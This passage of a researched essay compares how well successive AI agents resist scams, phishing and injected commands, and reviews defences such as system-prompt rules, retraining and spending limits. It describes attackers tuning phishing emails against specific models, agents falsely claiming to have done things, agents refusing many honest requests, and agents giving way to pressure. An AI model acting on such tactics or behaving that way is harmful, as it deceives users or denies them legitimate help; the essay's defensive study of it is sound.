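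GPT-5.4's lead also disappeared in English. It fell for 69 of the English tasks, compared with 65 for Opus 4.6 and 62 for Gemini 3.1, which had done much worse than either of the others in Chinese. The order of the three in English could be chance, but GPT-5.4's decline from Chinese to English is not. The success rate of workplace scams rose the most, from 31.7% in Chinese to 65.0% in English across the main group of models. GPT-6 has no English result, and its Chinese result is a poor guide to how it would handle scams in English.

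GPT-5.4 also played the attacker in every conversation, including those in which it was the target. It might be unusually susceptible or unusually resistant to its own way of arguing, and He and colleagues acknowledge that another attacker could produce different results. Using one attacker throughout keeps the comparison fair, but it also means that GPT-6 faced an attacker from the previous generation. Real fraudsters can switch to newer models too. If attackers and targets improve at the same rate, a test with a fixed attacker will show progress even though a shop would be deceived as often as before.

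### The persuasion studies and the shop

The Wharton studies suggest faster progress than SEA does. Persuasive messages raised compliance by about 39 percentage points in the 2025 study, which tested GPT-4o mini, and by 16 points in the 2026 study, which tested three models. Meincke and colleagues describe reasoning models as more resistant, but not consistently.

They give other reasons for the smaller effect. The earlier model was smaller and did not reason before answering, and one of the earlier requests, for an insult, was easier to grant. The researchers also wrote new messages and changed the scoring. Any of these changes could have shrunk the effect without the models becoming harder to persuade.

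Compliance without persuasion was about the same in both studies, but this does not show that the two tests were equally hard, because the researchers chose borderline requests for the later one. Two of the three later models also came from companies other than OpenAI. Sending the original 28,000 messages to GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's newer small model, would have measured progress more directly.

Anthropic's shop improved too. It started to make money in its second phase, when newer models replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7, and weeks with a loss became rare. But Anthropic changed much else at the same time. Claudius got the customer records and the list of costs, and with that list Sonnet 3.7 would presumably have sold fewer tungsten cubes at a loss. Claudius also got a web browser for comparing suppliers and a way to collect payment before placing an order. New instructions made it research the price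 and delivery time before quoting, and Anthropic counts such procedures among the changes that helped most.

The customers' tactics also changed. Staff who had tired of asking for discounts moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price or persuading Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji. Anthropic kept adjusting the setup and says the phases are not clearly separated.

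The company did not train a model for the shop or add special defences against manipulation, so neither can explain the improvement. But it credits the better results mainly to honest transactions, and says that the same eagerness to please still made Claudius an easy target for determined testers. The newsroom is also a poor comparison, because the setup changed along with the model and the journalists had already practised on the first version.

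### Phishing and other ordinary-looking requests

The largest gains on a single test appear in SCAM, a benchmark from the password-manager company 1Password. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes how eight models handled 30 workplace situations, three times each. An agent might find a link to a lookalike website while going through a user's inbox, or a message from a contractor whose address is one letter off. A few scenarios use injected commands, but most rely on ordinary deception.

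In 1Password's test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 37.9% for safe behaviour and the later GPT-5.2 scored 81.0%. Within Google's Flash product line, the score rose from 34.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 75.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. 1Password has a commercial interest in showing that agents mishandle passwords, but it has less obvious reason to exaggerate the difference between older and newer models. The company has published the scenarios and scoring, so others can repeat the test.

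SCAM mainly measures whether an agent notices a danger during an errand. Nobody pleads with the agent or argues when it refuses, as the kettle customer would. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.4%, typed a user's real password into a lookalike page and only then explained that the address was false. In another scenario, every model, on every run, forwarded meeting notes to a colleague without mentioning the passwords in them. Nobody was trying to deceive the models in that scenario. The user's request was innocent, and none of the models checked what they were sending.

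Attackers who study a model can deceive it much more often than these fixed traps do. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, first tested agents running on six recent models with old phishing emails, many from collections made in the 2000s. The agents caught every one. The researchers then had a model repeatedly revise its instructions for writing phishing emails, keeping each change that made a particular agent fail more often. They ruled out injected commands and rejected emails that looked unrealistic. The agent running on Qwen3.7-Plus caught none of the emails written for it and complied with 83% of them. The agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 still caught every email written for it.

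Tan and colleagues tuned a set of instructions against each of the six models and wrote a seventh, general set. They then sent the same seven batches of emails, one from each set, to agents running on nine other models. The counts below are totals across the seven batches for seven of those nine models.

| Model | Complied with phishing emails (of 82) | Reported harmless emails (of 58) |
|---|---|---|
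| GPT-5 mini | 25 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 10 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 24 |

The newer GPT and Gemini models did far better than the older ones, but they are also much larger, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from age. Haiku 4.5, a small model about as old as GPT-5 mini, complied with only six phishing emails and reported hardly any harmless ones, which suggests that neither age nor size determines how easily a model is deceived. Anthropic's training probably accounts for some of Haiku's performance.

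GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 were never deceived, but they also reported between a third and two fifths of the harmless emails. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the same kind of caution that GPT-5.4 showed in SEA. An assistant that reported every third message from a colleague would soon annoy its user, who might then stop reading its warnings.

Tan and colleagues also tested two closer predecessors, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, on emails written from the six tuned sets of instructions. GPT-5.4 complied with about 4% of them and Grok 4.20 with about 13%, while GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 complied with none. GPT-5.6 also set aside or reported every phishing email, while GPT-5.4 did so about 70% of the time. These results are encouraging, but Tan and colleagues had tuned one of the six sets against GPT-5.4 and another against Grok 4.20, and none against the newer models. The test therefore doesn't show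 how GPT-5.6 would handle emails from a fraudster who had refined them against it.

Many of the emails that worked best posed as the next step in a job already under way, such as a message from a supposed colleague who has reviewed the plan for a software project and just needs an access code to finish it. Across the emails tuned to the six models, this framing was correlated with more model failures, and claims of authority and urgency with fewer. The correlations were weak, but a small experiment had similar results. When emails used the general instructions, GPT-5.4 caught a quarter of them and complied with a sixth. When Tan and colleagues replaced the appearance of ongoing work with authority and urgency, it caught all of them and complied with none. Gemini 3.5 Flash also caught all of the authoritative, urgent emails.

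This resembles the phishing tests, in which hospital workers ignored an email about a password but clicked on one about holidays. Most lists of warning signs include blunt authority and false deadlines, and models' training data surely includes many such lists, but a dull email about a project looks like thousands of legitimate ones.

### What developers publish

System cards, the reports that developers release with new models, contain longer series of results, but most of these concern injected commands. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from the Claude Opus 5 card for how often at least one of an attacker's 15 attempts succeeds. The rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. On the same benchmark, the rate for OpenAI's models hardly changed, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

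These figures call for some caution because Anthropic published them about its own product and its competitors'. But the Japanese site TechFeed reports that Anthropic designed the test with the security firm Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States, and that the benchmark applies 1,130 attacks to 28 scenarios.

Comparable results do not go back very far. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The 33.6% cannot be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0% because the two figures come from different tests. According to TechFeed, Anthropic replaced the older test because its newer models had nearly reached the top score.

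The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's finding that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But in independent tests by Edelman and colleagues that gave attackers more freedom, the same model obeyed about three in ten disguised commands. Both results can be right, because a model that resists one set of attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

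The other large developers have not published results that can be assembled into a comparable series. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI reported results for GPT-5.5 from an internal test, whereas Anthropic used different tests for Opus 4.8. In another comparison, VentureBeat reports that Google's card for Gemini 3 describes resistance to injection only as an improvement on earlier models and gives no success rates. Without those rates, the reported improvement does little to help a business judge its risk.

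The cards contain much less about stories. Anthropic's summary of its agentic tests on Opus 5 lists misuse of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations and injected commands. Anthropic also tested how Opus 5 handles harmful requests over several turns, which is closer to dealing with a persistent customer, and the model behaved much as Opus 4.8 had. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and more resistant to misuse, but slightly more willing to follow a harmful system prompt. Less sycophancy should help against a customer who insists it has been three weeks when it has been seven, but it is unclear whether it helps against one who says she has lost her job.

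As models get better at resisting injected commands, attackers may also return to stories, since a friendly email is little harder to write than a blunt command. OpenAI has already seen attackers make this shift. In December 2025, the company compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

### Which stories work less well

The evidence for improvement is strongest for crude uses of false authority and urgency, and for familiar phishing emails. Several recent models catch nearly all of these. SCAM tests successive Gemini Flash and GPT models on the same scenarios and finds large gains, but the scenarios mix several kinds of deception and don't isolate authority. AgentPhishing tests authority and urgency directly, but only on two recent models and none of their predecessors. Claims of authority can still work in conversation. In the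 Wharton study, they persuaded the three newer models somewhat more often than control messages did.

Requests that look like routine work are harder to judge. GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 handled emails containing such requests better than GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 did. The instructions were the same, but the emails sometimes differed. Some recent models from other developers did badly. The newer models also had an advantage because no attacker had practised on them.

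The only close comparison of models on long frauds by someone posing as a relative is between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 on the Chinese tasks in SEA, and it shows no measurable progress. GPT-6 gave away money or information in about one conversation in six. A parent needing money for a hospital bill is an ordinary situation, and refusing to help seems unkind, unlike refusing to open a strange link. If models learn from human text how people treat their families, and from raters to be considerate, progress would likely be slowest on this kind of fraud.

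No developer or independent tester appears to have published results across successive models for flattery in a shop or for the simplest sob story, in which a customer who is not owed a refund says she needs the money. Newer models do not necessarily resist every social tactic better. The door-in-the-face technique, for example, worked on Claude Opus 5 but backfired on the older Haiku 4.5.

Testing whether newer models are harder to deceive would take two sets of conversations. In the first, testers would give each new model the sob stories that worked on its predecessor, to see whether the developer has fixed a known weakness. In the second, an attacker would practise on the new model for as long as it had practised on the old one. Both sets should include some customers who are owed the money they ask for, because otherwise a model that refuses everyone will again look like the hardest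 to deceive.

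## What makes models harder to deceive, and at what cost

A shop can make its agent harder to deceive without waiting for a newer model. It can give the agent procedures to follow, put a second agent in charge of it, add rules to its system prompt, switch to a retrained version, or limit how much the agent can give away.

These remedies also test the explanations. If agents give in because they lack information, procedures that supply it should help. If training has made them too eager to please, different training should help even when the agent learns nothing new about the customer. If models respond to pressure much as people do, supervision and other safeguards for human staff should protect models too.

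### The price of suspicion

A remedy can look effective just because it makes the agent refuse more people. Suppose the shop decides to grant late refund requests from customers in genuine hardship. A thousand customers tell a story of hardship, and 50 of the stories are false. The table shows how many customers each of the three invented agents from the earlier example would refund.

| Agent | Honest customers paid (of 950) | Liars paid (of 50) |
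|---|---|---|
| X | 760 | 30 |
| Y | 380 | 10 |
| Z | 855 | 5 |

If the shop replaces X with Y, which refuses more refunds, it stops 20 more liars but turns away 380 more honest customers, or 19 for every liar. At $80 a refund, the shop saves $1,600, so the change is worthwhile only if turning away an honest customer costs less than about $4.20 in lost business and goodwill.

Y's reluctance makes more sense when fraud is expensive or common. If each false story cost $3,000, Y would be a better choice than X as long as turning away an honest person cost less than about $158. If half of the thousand stories were false, Y would avoid 200 more losses than X and turn away 200 more honest people. Z does better than both in all these cases because it is better at telling true stories from false ones. If a remedy only makes X behave like Y, the shop could have got the same result for free by telling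 the agent to refuse more often.

### Procedures and a second agent

In Anthropic's shop, Claudius quoted higher prices and longer delivery times once it had to research both first, but its quotes also became more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to an institutional memory that keeps employees from repeating common mistakes.

Claudius made better decisions once it had to collect the facts first, as the missing-context explanation would predict. But most of the improvement came in dealings where nobody was trying to deceive it. Looking up a price protects the shop from a customer who lies about what an item costs elsewhere, but the agent can check a customer's claim that the regional office approved her refund only if the office keeps a record of approvals that the agent can search.

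The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, was less successful. It cut discounts and halved the number of items given away, but it approved most requests for leniency, and refunds tripled. One of its rules barred Claudius from setting a price that left a margin below 50%. A refund gives up the whole sale without changing the price, so the agents could be just as generous without breaking that rule. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Seymour.

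Anthropic says it makes sense that Seymour had many of Claudius's blind spots, because both ran on the same model. A second reviewer is useful only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an agent accepts 20% of false stories, and a supervisor also accepts 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of false stories get past both. But a copy of the agent will tend to accept the same stories, so the two together may still accept nearly 20%. Telling the copy to be strict may make it refuse more often, but doesn't give it a new way to recognise false stories.

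Seymour, the supervisor, also heard about many customers from Claudius, who asked for leniency on their behalf. By then the customer's story had already persuaded Claudius, so Seymour had to overrule a colleague as well as doubt a stranger.

A second agent might do better if it had different information, such as the order records without the customer's pleading, or if it ran on a different model. In the tests on fraudulent websites, agents running on different models sometimes raised the same concern and then made opposite decisions, so one could have stopped the other's payment. Anthropic reports no trial of a supervisor running on another developer's model. It thinks Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered custom clothing for the shop, worked out better than Seymour partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

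### Adding rules to the system prompt

SEA's ordinary system prompt already told agents to check suspicious requests. He et al. added five firmer rules for two of the models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. The agent had to confirm the requester's identity through an independent channel before any transfer, check claims with people in the user's address book, look up websites before visiting them, never enter passwords on an outside page, and put checking ahead of urgency.

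The main change was that the agent no longer relied on suspicion to decide when to check a request. Similarly, a clerk who must phone the office about every late refund will do so even when the customer seems honest.

On the Chinese tasks, the rules cut the attack success rate from 18.1% to 0.6% (one task out of 160) for GPT-5.4 and from 61.8% to 36.9% for GLM-5. They helped less in English, where the rate fell from 43.1% to 16.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 53.7% to 35.0% for GLM-5. When the attacker also used injected commands in English, the rules barely helped GPT-5.4 (72.5% without them and 70.6% with them).

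With the rules, GLM-5's ungrounded action claims on the Chinese tasks, where it said it had done things it hadn't, rose from 187 to 221. He et al. conclude that the model learned to talk about safety instead of using its tools. This is only half right, because the share of claims that GLM-5 verified also doubled, from 15.3% to 31.8%. The rules didn't increase ungrounded claims in general. GPT-5.4 made fewer with the rules than without them, and GLM-5's count hardly changed in English.

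The table shows the rules' drawbacks by comparing attack success rates on the Chinese tasks with results on SEA's 40 honest requests in Chinese. The last row is for a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers retrained.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Honest requests carried out | Carried out after checking | Honest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
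| GPT-5.4 with safety rules | 0.6% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 100% | 10.0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 with safety rules | 36.9% | 90.0% | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, retrained | 38.8% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 5.0% |

(The agents neither refused nor completed the remaining requests.)

With the rules, GLM-5 changed in the way one would want, refusing four of 40 honest requests and checking nearly all the others before paying. GPT-5.4 carried out 11 honest requests with or without the rules, but the rules made it check all 11 first instead of five. Its outright refusals rose from 18 to 22. The rules stopped almost all the remaining fraud without reducing the number of honest people who got their money, which was already very low. Few users would keep an assistant that refuses more than half of their relatives' genuine requests.

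The honest requests were also easier than the scams. They had a calm tone, and the agent could reach everyone it needed to ask, which it could not do in half of the scam tasks. The two sets of tasks are therefore too different to give a meaningful d′.

The rules gave the agents no new tools and no new facts about the attacker. GLM-5 could have made the same phone calls without the rules, so a lack of information can't be the only reason it had been paying. These results fit the version of Schneier and Raghavan's argument in which models lack the reflex to stop and check, and they show that a few lines of text can partly make up for that.

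Basta and colleagues tested an instruction for models answering exam questions, where the model can't call anyone to check a user's claim. They told models to treat insistence, claimed expertise, emotional appeals and reports that others agree as reasons to re-check an answer, but not to change it. The models were to change an answer only if a specific argument or fact survived re-examination, and to ask for a reason if the user gave none. The table shows how often each of three models gave way to a user who claimed expertise, before and after the instruction was added.

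| Model | Gave way when the user was wrong | Gave way when the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.7% → 0.7% | 60.8% → 31.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% → 10.7% | 98.6% → 38.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62.0% → 78.0% | 87.6% → 86.7% |

GPT-6 Luna accepted corrections less readily but got no better at telling good ones from bad ones. Its c, which measures resistance to corrections, rose from 0.60 to 1.40. Its d′, which measures how well it separates good corrections from bad ones, rose only from 1.75 to 1.86, well within the margin of error. The instruction made Ministral abandon correct answers more often.

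Only Llama clearly got better at telling valid corrections from invalid ones, and mainly when the user cited a textbook. In those cases it gave up 70% of its correct answers instead of 96%, and still accepted almost every valid correction. For the other kinds of pressure, a simple warning not to just agree with the user worked about as well. Llama had also been giving way almost every time, which left little discrimination to measure, so part of the gain may only reflect that it became measurable.

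A few sentences of instruction cut Llama's concessions to a mistaken expert from 97% to 11%, so its tendency to agree is not deeply fixed. But in most cases the instruction turned an agent like X into one like Y. Basta and colleagues conclude that better discrimination will probably require something beyond prompting, such as a way for agents to verify what users say.

Their instruction also included an exception telling models to accept facts about a user's own situation that only the user could know. This is sensible when someone mentions an allergy, but it also covers sob stories about losing a job. An agent that followed the instruction perfectly would believe the kettle customer, and only the refund policy would protect the shop. The researchers did not test the instruction on the customer-support task, so its effect on what agents do is unknown.

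### Rewarding each step

He and colleagues also retrained Qwen3-8B, which had fallen for more of the Chinese scams than any other model. In their method, META-SEA, the model practises against a con artist played by GPT-5.4 and gets a reward after each turn of the conversation:

r_t = Σ r_tool(a_i) + r_resist

Here a_i is each tool the agent uses during turn t. Phoning a relative or searching for a hospital earns points. Sending money or opening saved passwords loses points, with larger penalties for more dangerous actions. The last term is a bonus for holding out under pressure. When the conversation ends, the agent gains another 1.0 if the attack failed and loses 0.5 if it succeeded. The training algorithm runs each task several times and makes the agent more likely to repeat the steps that earned more than the alternatives.

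The rewards for single steps are meant to teach checking. Suppose one agent immediately refuses the person claiming to be the mother, while another phones the real mother and then refuses. Both would get the same reward if it depended only on the outcome, and refusing immediately is easier to learn.

The con artist, GPT-5.4, also improves during training. Its weights stay fixed, but it keeps notes on what worked and rewrites its scams after each conversation. Training started from 48 scams that GPT-5.4 had written and used none of the 320 test tasks. The researchers mixed in two honest requests for every three attacks and rewarded the agent for carrying out the honest ones, so that it would not learn to refuse everyone.

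Training reduced the attack success rate from 84.3% to 38.8% in Chinese and from 90.0% to 41.3% in English. Of the 40 honest requests in Chinese, the trained model refused only two and checked 31 before paying. Its ungrounded action claims on the Chinese tasks fell from 120 to 37, even though the reward did not penalise them. Its score on a mathematics test hardly changed.

Prompting did much less for the same model. When He and colleagues had another model search for the best safety prompt, Qwen3-8B still fell for 73.8% of the attacks and made twice as many ungrounded claims. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate only the replies that had earned rewards lowered the rate to 56.3%.

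The evidence that the step-by-step rewards caused the improvement is weaker. In a smaller test with 40 tasks, a version trained only on the outcome fell for 19 attacks and the full method fell for 16, a difference that could easily be chance. The two versions differed more in how often they checked claims. The outcome-only version verified 14.2% of them and the full method 25.2%. More training did not keep helping. After two more rounds, the full-method model fell for 18 of the 40 attacks and checked less often.

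The retrained model still receives its input as one sequence of tokens and has the same tools, so neither can explain why the original model was as gullible as it was. This supports the view that training matters most, though it does not show that raters' preference for agreeable replies caused the problem. Qwen3-8B may instead never have been trained on conversations with con artists.

GPT-5.4 played the con artist in both training and testing, inside the same simulated apps, so the model may have learned to resist GPT-5.4's habits in particular. OpenAI takes a similar approach to protecting its browser agent from injected commands. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, it trains language models to discover new attacks, then trains the agent on the ones that succeed. A fraudster who uses an attack those models have not tried would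 still have an advantage.

### Training models to accept good arguments

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) shows the effect of training models only to resist persuasion. The researchers had two small models argue about trivia questions. At each turn, the models wrote several possible replies, some as a persuader using logic, emotion or credentials, and some as a listener who was either open or stubborn, so the argument split into many branches. Each reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. A reply such as "I disagree" could therefore score well if it led to the right answer later.

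The researchers then used preference training to make the higher-scoring replies more likely. They trained one version of each model only on examples of resisting bad arguments, a second only on examples of accepting good ones, and a third on an equal mix.

| Llama 3.1 70B | Kept correct answers | Accepted valid corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Trained only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% |
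| Trained only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Trained on both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The version trained only to resist became almost impossible to correct, and it did not even keep more of its correct answers on this test. In some runs it learned to refuse to answer at all. On another test, which contained only false arguments, it adopted misinformation 15.1% of the time, compared with 60.8% before training. The balanced version did so 22.7% of the time, so a developer who used only that test would have chosen the worse model.

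If we count every lost correct answer as a concession, balanced training raised d′ from about 0.4 to 1.3, meaning the model got better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A shop would want this kind of improvement. The result also supports the second explanation, since rewarding different replies made the model much less likely to abandon correct answers. However, these 2024 experiments used trivia questions, and the models were not handling money.

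Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how a smaller balanced model decided when to change its mind. They could predict its choice about 96% of the time using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the other one. It had learned to switch when the new answer seemed more plausible. That works for trivia, where true answers tend to seem more plausible to a model that has read a lot. But false stories of hardship are usually plausible, because liars choose them for that reason. This training might help the shop's agent with a customer who misquotes the refund policy, but it gives the agent no way to know whether a customer has really lost a job.

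A later study, *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), applied the same distinction to conversations with three rounds of persuasion. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of examples that rewarded only rebutting misinformation, and on a second set that also rewarded accepting correct appeals. The questions covered safety and general knowledge.

### Ranking instructions by source

Developers also train models to obey the shop over the customer. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's recent work on this, which develops a method that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. The model should follow the highest-ranking instruction first, then each lower-ranking one in turn, ignoring any that conflicts with those it has already accepted. If a customer asks for an answer in French and a refund on a seven-week-old kettle, the agent should refuse the refund in French.

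Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini on simple tasks, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacker model wrote a message in a lower-ranking role, tried it on the current version of GPT-5 mini, and revised it several times to make it more effective. A short program then checked whether the reply had followed the rule, since a second language model might have made mistakes. In other tasks, the request only looked forbidden. For example, the instructions might say that a password was not confidential, and the model would fail if it refused to reveal it.

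The model's average score on 16 tests of this ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. On a separate test of needless refusals, the model did about as well as before. In ordinary chats, a measure of how much users would like its replies fell from 0.46 to 0.40. One would expect this small drop if pleasing users conflicts with resisting pressure from them, but the measure concerns style and may have little to do with refusals.

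This training directly addresses fabricated authority by teaching the model to rank messages by the channel they arrive through, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires. If the shop forbids late refunds, the agent should refuse one to someone who claims to be a regional manager, however convincing she is.

Suppose instead that the shop allows late refunds if the regional office has approved them, and the customer says it approved hers. Her message doesn't conflict with any instruction, and the ranking doesn't settle whether the agent should believe her claim. The same is true of a hardship story in a shop that makes exceptions for hardship. Better ranking could therefore make a model much harder to command without making it much harder to lie to. In SEA, GPT-6 resisted injected commands much better than GPT-5.4 did, but it resisted plain stories only about as well. That would fit this explanation,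 though the results don't show which training was responsible.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

In its March 2026 piece on designing agents, OpenAI argues that developers should expect some deceptions to succeed and should limit the harm they do. Many companies use filters that look for malicious text before it reaches the agent. OpenAI says these filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

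OpenAI compares the agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Her employer gives her rules but knows that some customers will mislead or threaten her, so ordinary software caps the refunds each customer can get and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the same job would be subject to and applying them to the agent.

ChatGPT has a similar safeguard for information. When the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the software either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a dangerous action for it to take, so restricting the action works even if the agent completely believes the attacker's story.

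An agent in SEA checked the story it was told, but accomplices confirmed the emergency and it sent $6,550. A more suspicious agent might have refused, but it might also have refused a mother whose husband really was in hospital. If the payment app had required the owner's approval to send more than $500 a day, the con artist would have got $500. The limit would work whether the agent lacked context, tended to please people or had learned to help its family, so we couldn't tell from its success which explanation is right.

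Limits also have drawbacks. An honest customer with a large claim has to wait for a person, who can also be deceived. Limits are also harder to set for an agent with a wide range of tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that its browser agent can do much of what its user can do in a browser, including sending money and deleting files, and that this is also what makes it useful. The company's safety advice leaves users with part of the agent's work. The Decoder reports that it advises people to use the agent without logging in to their accounts where possible, to read its requests for confirmation carefully, and to avoid broad instructions.

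A limit on one action can also leave another unrestricted. In the newsroom, the second version of Claudius could not place an order above $80 without permission, but it could still set every price in the machine to zero. A shop that caps refunds therefore needs to cap discounts, store credits and price cuts too.
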